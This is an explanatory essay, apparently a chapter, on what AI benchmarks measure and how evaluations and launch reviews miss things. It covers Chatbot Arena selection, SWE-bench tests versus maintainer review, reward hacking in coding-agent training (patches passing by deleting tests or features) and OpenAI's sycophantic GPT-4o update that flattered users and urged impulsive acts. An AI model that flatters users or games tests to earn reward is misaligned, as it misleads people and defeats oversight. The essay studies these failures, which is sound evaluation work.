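One way to find out what a benchmark measures is to see which other benchmarks rank models in the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was meant to test. If the groupings are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly to each other than either does to a knowledge benchmark. Psychologists call this pattern convergent and discriminant validity, and look for it in tests such as the Eyes Test.

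Labels for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge did not distinguish the benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly or not at all.

Desai and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by question format: multiple choice, written answers that a program matches to a key, and written answers that another language model marks. For a pair of benchmarks, sharing a format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same ability did.

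A striking example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. In line with this, models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

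BBQ produces both an accuracy score and a bias score, but companies more often report accuracy, which is frequently the only bias result they publish with a new model. This is a clear case of proxy pruning, because the fuller measure already exists. A company that publishes only accuracy can appear to have reduced bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

Safety benchmarks that agree only weakly may still be good. "Bias", for example, can mean many things, and good tests of different kinds of bias might well disagree. Desai and colleagues also found that their method could detect a real distinction. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, as one would expect if some models are generally more cautious.

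### Choosing the best of several attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids answer keys by asking people which model they prefer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the more helpful one. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, and we ignore ties, it should win this share of their contests:

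1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, a company that tested ten versions could raise its best score by about 100 points. In real experiments on the site, submitting several versions could help even when they were identical or nearly so.

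LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any company could submit more models, and that it published scores only for models that companies went on to release. It also said the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck.

A rough calculation gives the operators some support on that last point. With 3,000 votes for each version, the standard error of a rating is about six points, so the best of ten identical versions would look only about ten points better than it is. For a company to gain 100 points by choosing the best of ten, the versions' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like them.

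But voters may like an answer for being long, cheerful or neatly formatted, and a company that uses their votes to choose among many versions of a model is likely to pick one with more of those qualities. The rating can then become a worse guide to which model is most useful, even if it accurately reflects voters' preferences. That would be a closed proxy failure. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked below several models that were months older. The operators then tightened their rules.

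### What a composite index adds and hides

Any one benchmark covers little, so several organisations combine many of them into a composite score. The best known is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights four categories equally.

| Category | What enters, with its share of the total |
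|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects (15%), tasks across office software (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | Changes to real open-source software (15%), tasks in a command-line terminal (10%) |
| Science | Research tasks in a terminal (15%), difficult physics problems (10%) |
| General | Factual accuracy (10%), not making up answers (5%), expert exam questions (10%) |

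A total can hide very uneven abilities. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and only 13.0 for science. A total can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose a new version of a model improves its accuracy on factual questions by 20 percentage points, but its rate of made-up answers rises by 40 percentage points. It gains two index points for accuracy and loses two for making things up, so its total stays the same, even though the change would probably matter a great deal to a law firm.

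Weighting the four categories equally is a choice, and other users might reasonably weight them differently. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* provides some alternatives, weighting the abilities separately for fields such as law, healthcare and finance according to how often they appear in that field's work. The main index excludes cost, speed and performance in other languages, which the company reports elsewhere.

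The inputs to the index have become richer over time, which is the opposite of pruning. In 2026 Artificial Analysis removed two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond) and a competition with whole-number answers. It added business projects in which a model must produce files such as spreadsheets and reports, and graders assess the analysis and presentation as well as the facts. The graders are language models, so their judgments are also proxies. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when it changed some of its graders in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

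These updates make it hard to track progress with the index. The current physics test, for example, leaves out 30 of 70 problems because seven leading models solved them on every attempt. The same model scores lower on the remaining 40 than on the full set.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to long comparisons. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by estimating how difficult each one is. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and a simplified version of its formula is:

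expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a is 1, an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 2. A model that scores 90% on the easy benchmark has a capability of about 2.2, while one that scores 75% on the hard benchmark has about 3.1. The formula can therefore compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models have taken both benchmarks. It assumes that all the benchmarks measure one underlying capability.

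### The case for a single number

A good deal of evidence supports that assumption. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

When correlations are this high, leaving out some benchmarks loses little information. If nine benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, the total of any three correlates at 0.96 with the total of all nine, and a single benchmark correlates at 0.86. Like Dawes's crude formulas, a short list with rough weights can do nearly as well as a complete one. Someone who only wants to know whether this year's models are generally better than last year's could safely prune most of the list.

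These correlations depend partly on which models are compared. Among children aged four to 16, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because older children are taller and know more words, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly finds that the general abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

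Customers usually compare the latest models with one another, not with models from 2019. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters most when people use a leaderboard to compare the latest models.

There is also evidence that one number misses some differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single factor explained about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but worse at advanced mathematics and at interpreting images. Other studies have found one factor or three, and *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to the researchers' different choices of models and benchmarks.

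Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything they do, or many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but pruning is riskier if the abilities are separate, because a skill could fall behind once nobody measures it or trains models for it. With one deep ability, the unmeasured skill would improve anyway.

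The rise in capability is real. According to Epoch AI, the best FrontierMath score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score reached 94% by September 2026. Corrections to the problems account for some of the later increase, but models have also succeeded at work that FrontierMath never tested. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called this the most important result of the year in his field so far.

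Those proofs show that high scores on FrontierMath reflect more than a talent for finding numerical answers. They don't show which explanation of the general factor is right, because developers may have trained their models to write proofs as well. Epoch AI also has a benchmark of unsolved research questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Solving one is itself mathematical research, so the result needs far less interpretation than a percentage does.

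## SWE-bench: passing the tests and writing acceptable code

A benchmark made of real programming jobs should also need little interpretation, because fixing a bug is useful in itself. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Each task starts from an issue, a public report of a bug or a missing feature. An AI model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code (its repository) from before anyone resolved the issue. The model then writes a patch, a set of changes to that code.

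The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch has not broken unrelated features. A model solves the task only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version.

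The tests come from the original human fixes. Programmers had submitted these as pull requests, which ask a project to adopt a patch, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) had decided whether to merge them. SWE-bench keeps the tests but leaves out the maintainer, who would usually also ask:

- Can other programmers read the code?
- Does the documentation explain the new behaviour?
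- Do new tests cover the change, so that a later edit cannot undo it unnoticed?
- Does the design suit the rest of the project, or does it duplicate code that already exists?
- Does the patch change anything it should have left alone?

This is pruning in the wide sense, because the fuller evaluation existed for every task. The pruning was reasonable because a computer can run the same tests on every new model's patches, while maintainers would have to read hundreds of patches each time.

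### Sound tests and complete tests

Suppose an issue asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the hidden tests check only 2023 and 2024. A patch that checks only whether the year is divisible by four will pass, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900. If the tests call the function "is_leap", a name that isn't in the issue, a correct patch that names it "leap_year" will fail.

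Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Checking only two years makes the leap-year test unsound, and requiring an unannounced name makes it incomplete. These errors push a score in opposite directions:

test score − true success rate = share of false passes − share of false failures

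If 60 of 100 patches pass the tests, but 15 of those are wrong and 15 of the failed patches are right, the true success rate is also 60%, even though the test results are wrong for 30 patches.

Soundness also depends on the goal. Tests that catch every bug are a sound measure of whether code works, but not of whether a maintainer would accept it, because they cannot detect a confusing design.

SWE-bench Verified does not reliably measure even whether code works. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. Among patches from the 30 best agents, which are models equipped to run commands and edit files, about one in five that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Some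 of the added tests may fail correct patches, in which case the true drop is smaller.

### What human reviewers made of the same patches

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, compared automatic scoring with human review of the same work. It gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

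| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 2 of 4 |

The patches that passed the tests were still useful. METR roughly estimated that a person could make one mergeable in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original job took. The sample was also tiny. Even if maintainers would accept half of all patches that pass the tests, four rejections in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the code.

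METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study that avoided most of these problems. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from an AI. They ignored missing tests, because the models weren't asked to write any.

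Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a corrected rate of 50%. Every human patch passed the automatic tests, so the test scores needed no correction. The rates in the table are approximate averages across the five models, calculated from the published gaps.

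| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 57% | about 57% |
| Maintainer would merge | about 22% | about 33% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected a little under half of the patches that passed. The correction is imprecise because it rests on 47 human patches. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would make the 68% too high and the corrected gap too large.

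Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the problem at all, so the gap reflects both bugs the tests missed and qualities they did not check. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so that reviewer's strictness could account for some of pytest's larger gap.

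The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The result is a reason not to read a score of 60% as meaning that an agent can finish 60% of such jobs alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on a job that would take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on a job of about eight minutes. The eight-minute estimate is less certain than the gap in merge rates.

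### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same, citing faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4% rate does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve reliably.

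Most of the faults made the tests incomplete. One task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue description does not mention, so a correct patch fails if it has no function of that name. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

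Contamination was harder to avoid because both the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model mentioned both the parameter and the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all the models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

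Incomplete tests make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, but neither problem concerns code quality, which was not among OpenAI's reasons. Even if SWE-bench had perfect tests and secret tasks, patches that a maintainer would send back as unreadable would still pass.

The audit raises a doubt about the size of METR's gap, however. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests. But it did not choose those issues at random, and if valid patches fail more often than that, the true merge rate is higher and the gap is smaller.

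SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, has longer tasks but grades them much the same way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

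By these counts, the top score was partly unearned or lucky. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken ones. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes could be due to tests that checked too little, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements.

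### Bringing back the maintainer's questions

FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, along with grading criteria that cover most of what SWE-bench leaves out.

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
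|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the patch's own names and wording |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | Commands that build and check the project |
| Are the patch's own tests any good? | The tests must fail on the old, unfixed code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
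| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | A language model grades it against written criteria |

Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn points for each criterion they meet. Documentation has no category of its own, although METR's first study found it lacking in most patches.

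One FrontierCode task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning, but printed the remaining lines directly to the screen. The output is the same, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. FrontierCode treats this as a blocker. Criteria like this can make the benchmark incomplete in a new way, because another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a correction later.

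Its creators checked each task for both kinds of error before using it. Each task's author wrote a lazy or deliberately wrong patch to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition made the comparison itself and sells its own coding agent. Agents can also look up the original fix online. Some did in METR's 2025 study, and METR excluded those attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives such attempts a score of zero.

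*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines partial credit and blockers in a similar way, with 100 tasks from 87 projects. These tasks are much closer to substantial programming work than those in METR's SWE-bench sample. Half of the reference solutions change more than 471 lines, whereas the human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 on average.

### The case for tests, and the record of newer models

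Restoring the dropped questions takes a lot of developers' time. The first FrontierCode took more than 40 hours per task, or at least 6,000 hours in total, whereas SWE-bench could use tests that already existed. Tests are also consistent and open to inspection, like the formulas that Meehl compared with experts. Maintainers are less consistent, and those in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Working code may be all that matters for a script that someone will run once and delete.

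A merge is also only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Maintainers can also wrongly reject code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some pull requests with no explanation except that the code looked AI-generated. It was therefore important that METR did not reveal who wrote each patch.

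Newer models may have narrowed the gap between passing tests and writing code that maintainers would accept. In METR's data, most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, while more recent ones appear to speed them up. Developer speed is closer to what employers care about than any benchmark score. But a speedup does not show that the agents' patches became mergeable, because a developer can save time with an agent and still rewrite much of its code.

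*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on a 300-task version of SWE-bench. The newer models each solved 133 tasks, while the older Claude model solved 108 and the older DeepSeek model solved 79. On tasks that both models in a pair had solved, automatic checks for security and maintainability problems found no significant difference. These checks are a weak substitute for a maintainer because they cannot assess whether a design suits the project. Tasks that an older model can solve may also leave little room for improvement.

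The most recent scores come from autumn 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version with more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the user mentions only one.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 67.3% | 63.7% |

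In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the 100-task main set of the first FrontierCode with 34.3%. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, which suggests fast progress, although the two versions' rules are not exactly the same. Models are getting better at work that has to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests.

These scores don't measure the current size of METR's gap, because they average points on tasks chosen for their difficulty, and a model can lose points for incorrect code as well as for poorly written code. An Opus 5.5 score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its patches. METR's 24-point gap applies to models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to patches written in one attempt. The new benchmarks support only the narrower conclusion that even the best models still fall well short on difficult tasks when the grading includes the questions a maintainer would ask.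 Measuring the current gap would require repeating METR's study with patches from the latest models.

### When the tests become the reward

Developers use tests to train models as well as to measure finished ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward for coding agents as 1 if a patch passes every test and 0 if it does not.

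A false pass makes an evaluation score slightly too high, but it does more damage in training, where it teaches the model to write similar wrong patches. When tests reject correct patches, the model gets no reward for them and may learn to guess what the test writer had in mind.

*Merge-Bench* (2026) describes GenProg, an automated bug-fixing tool that predates the current language models. It randomly changed a program's code and kept the versions that did best on the tests. Its patches usually passed by deleting features or tests, or by working only for the inputs that the tests used.

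Sunehag shows that the easiest way to pass a test will miss the goal if passing takes less work, at minimum, than both passing and meeting the goal. Suppose an agent can write a messy patch in 2,000 words of output and a clean, documented one in 5,000, and both pass. A reward for passing treats them equally. If the developer also penalises long outputs to save money, training will favour the messy patch. Writing documentation then uses a limited resource that could otherwise raise the score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about partial scores.

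It is less clear how much of this has happened in practice. Models first learn from large amounts of human code, which gives them some habits of good style that training on tests may not change. If that training steadily reduced code quality, newer models should write worse code than older ones on the same tasks, but Sun and colleagues did not find this. However, the newer models may also have been rewarded for quality, which is hard to rule out because developers rarely publish their full training methods.

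Rewarding the share of tests that a patch passes gives partial credit to nearly correct patches, but it also gives 0.95 to a patch that does nothing if 95 of 100 tests already pass on the old code. Xu and colleagues instead group tests that the same patches fail, and give more weight to the groups that few patches pass. This method makes better use of the tests, but it still cannot reward anything they do not check.

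Developers can also reward the dropped qualities directly. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training coding agents with a model that grades their work against a list of criteria. Such a grader could reward readable code, but the agent may also learn to produce whatever impresses the grader, such as long comments that explain little. METR considers it an open question how well language models can replace automatic tests as a source of rewards.

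Whichever reward developers choose, they need a check that isn't used in training. If a company trains its agents on FrontierCode's criteria, a high FrontierCode score shows that the agents learned to meet those criteria, but maintainers who didn't help write them might still reject the code.

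## The GPT-4o update and other decisions about safety tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained and tested the model and why it released the update despite some testers' misgivings. Nearly everything outsiders know about the decision comes from this account.

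### Several small changes at once

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. They cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like the answer. An answer can score well on one signal and poorly on another, so the weight given to each signal affects which answers earn the most reward.

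The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

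A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and a candid answer scores three points higher than a flattering one on the main signal. Three changes then each shift the total by 1.25 points in favour of the flattering answer.

| Changes in the update | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| Any one | 1.75 |
| Any two | 0.50 |
| All three | −0.75 |

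If a team tested each change separately, training would still favour candour, and only the full combination would reverse the result. Braganza and colleagues argue that several inputs often offset one another's weaknesses, but here an extra input probably made the combined reward worse.

### Good scores and a model that "felt" off

OpenAI reviewed the finished model in four main ways.

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
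|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | What experienced staff noticed while using the model, informally called "vibe checks" | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |
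| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the testers explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said that the decision "was the wrong call".

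The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because thumbs ratings were both part of the new training reward and one of the measures in the test. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, that approval would also have improved its test results. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

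OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's own verdict is good evidence that the launch was a mistake, but it doesn't show how much harm the update did, and the company gave no estimate of how many people were misled or harmed.

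### What dropped out, and at which step

OpenAI collected the testers' impressions, and the people who made the final decision knew about them. The company discounted the impressions only at that last step, when it weighed them against the A/B test. This looks like quantification fixation, people's tendency to give more weight to information presented as numbers. But OpenAI may have trusted the users more without any bias towards numbers, because they outnumbered the testers or because it builds ChatGPT for them.

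The missing test for sycophancy is a different kind of gap, because OpenAI had never included one in its launch reviews and so had none to remove. But the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI had therefore recognised avoiding sycophancy as part of its goal, but left it out when it turned that goal into a list of launch tests. This fits the wide definition of pruning, with the Model Spec as the fuller standard. Hallucination (making things up) and deception were partly lost in the same way, because OpenAI tested for them but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

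The two gaps made each other worse. Without a sycophancy test, the testers were the only people likely to notice the problem before launch, and they had no score to support a vague impression.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch on qualitative evidence alone if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testing more weight, improve its other tests, let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

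OpenAI built the missing test within months. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, where lower is better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In an early test with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so while the improvement may well be real, a measure that played no part in training would be more convincing.

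OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on hallucination, deception and obeying restrictions. In one deception test, the search tool is broken and a model might pretend to have found something. Outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, evaluated the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. No section in the chapters on safety, health and alignment has sycophancy in its title, although the mental health tests may cover some of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described testing alignment when the company first deploys a model internally, well before customers can use it.

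Outsiders can see new tests more easily than they can tell whether OpenAI now gives testers' impressions more weight. The only evidence of that change would be launches OpenAI stopped for reasons it could not quantify.

### How often are vague doubts right?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers. That is easy to say in hindsight. We know about these testers' doubts because the launch went badly, and companies rarely publish accounts of staff who felt uneasy before a launch that went well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account does not mention how testers felt about the others. If they were uneasy about all of them, their unease in April gave the company very little information.

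Suppose a company makes 100 updates, and five have a serious fault. Testers feel uneasy about four of the faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only four of their 23 warnings, or 17%, are right. If the company cancelled every update with a warning, it would lose 19 good ones to stop four bad ones. Investigating all 23 for a few more days might catch most of the faults while only delaying the good updates.

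These rates are invented, and the real ones for AI launches are unknown. In medicine, though, researchers have counted the false alarms. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel and colleagues followed 3,369 children whom doctors in Belgium had examined and judged not to be seriously ill. In 46 cases, the doctor still felt that something was wrong.

| Doctor's feeling | Later admitted with a serious infection | Not admitted with one |
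|---|---|---|
| Something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The feeling was a false alarm 96% of the time, but children who prompted it were about 36 times as likely as the others to have a serious infection. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only six such infections. If it is roughly right, a second examination would be worthwhile whenever catching a missed infection is worth more than 23 times the cost of the examination, as it easily is for a disease that can kill a child within a day.

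By the same reasoning, the testers' unease about GPT-4o justified a short delay to find out what was bothering them, but not cancelling the update. A delay might still have failed, because a team investigating tone and style could have missed the flattery. But staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk, and a simple test for it is quick. A tester can pose first as an essay's proud author and then as a sceptical reader, and see whether the model's assessment of the essay changes. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, since OpenAI had all the necessary information before the launch.

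AI companies could measure their false alarm rates by recording testers' doubts before every launch, including launches that turn out well, and later checking which doubts were right.

### Staff surveys in place of saturated tests

Developers sometimes have to rely on staff judgment because a model has become too capable for the available tests to be informative. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. According to the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, the model scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to help rule out this ability.

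Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

In one sense, Anthropic did the opposite of pruning when it stopped relying on precise scores that had lost their meaning and asked people who used the model every day. But "0 of 16" is also an easy number to grasp, and it leaves out why each person said no. The sample is also small. If 17% of similar employees would have said yes, about 5% of groups of 16 would still include no one who said yes. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging.

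People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but estimated afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those developers used earlier models on their own projects, so the result does not show that Anthropic's employees were wrong. But it is a good reason to check such estimates against measured work, especially when they range from 30% to 700%.

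Google combines judgment with other evidence in what it calls a holistic assessment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, although it has automated some of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Someone still has to decide what counts as significant acceleration, but readers can see some of the facts behind the decision, and Google can collect the same figures for its next model.

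### GPT-6.1 Astra: the warning that stopped a launch

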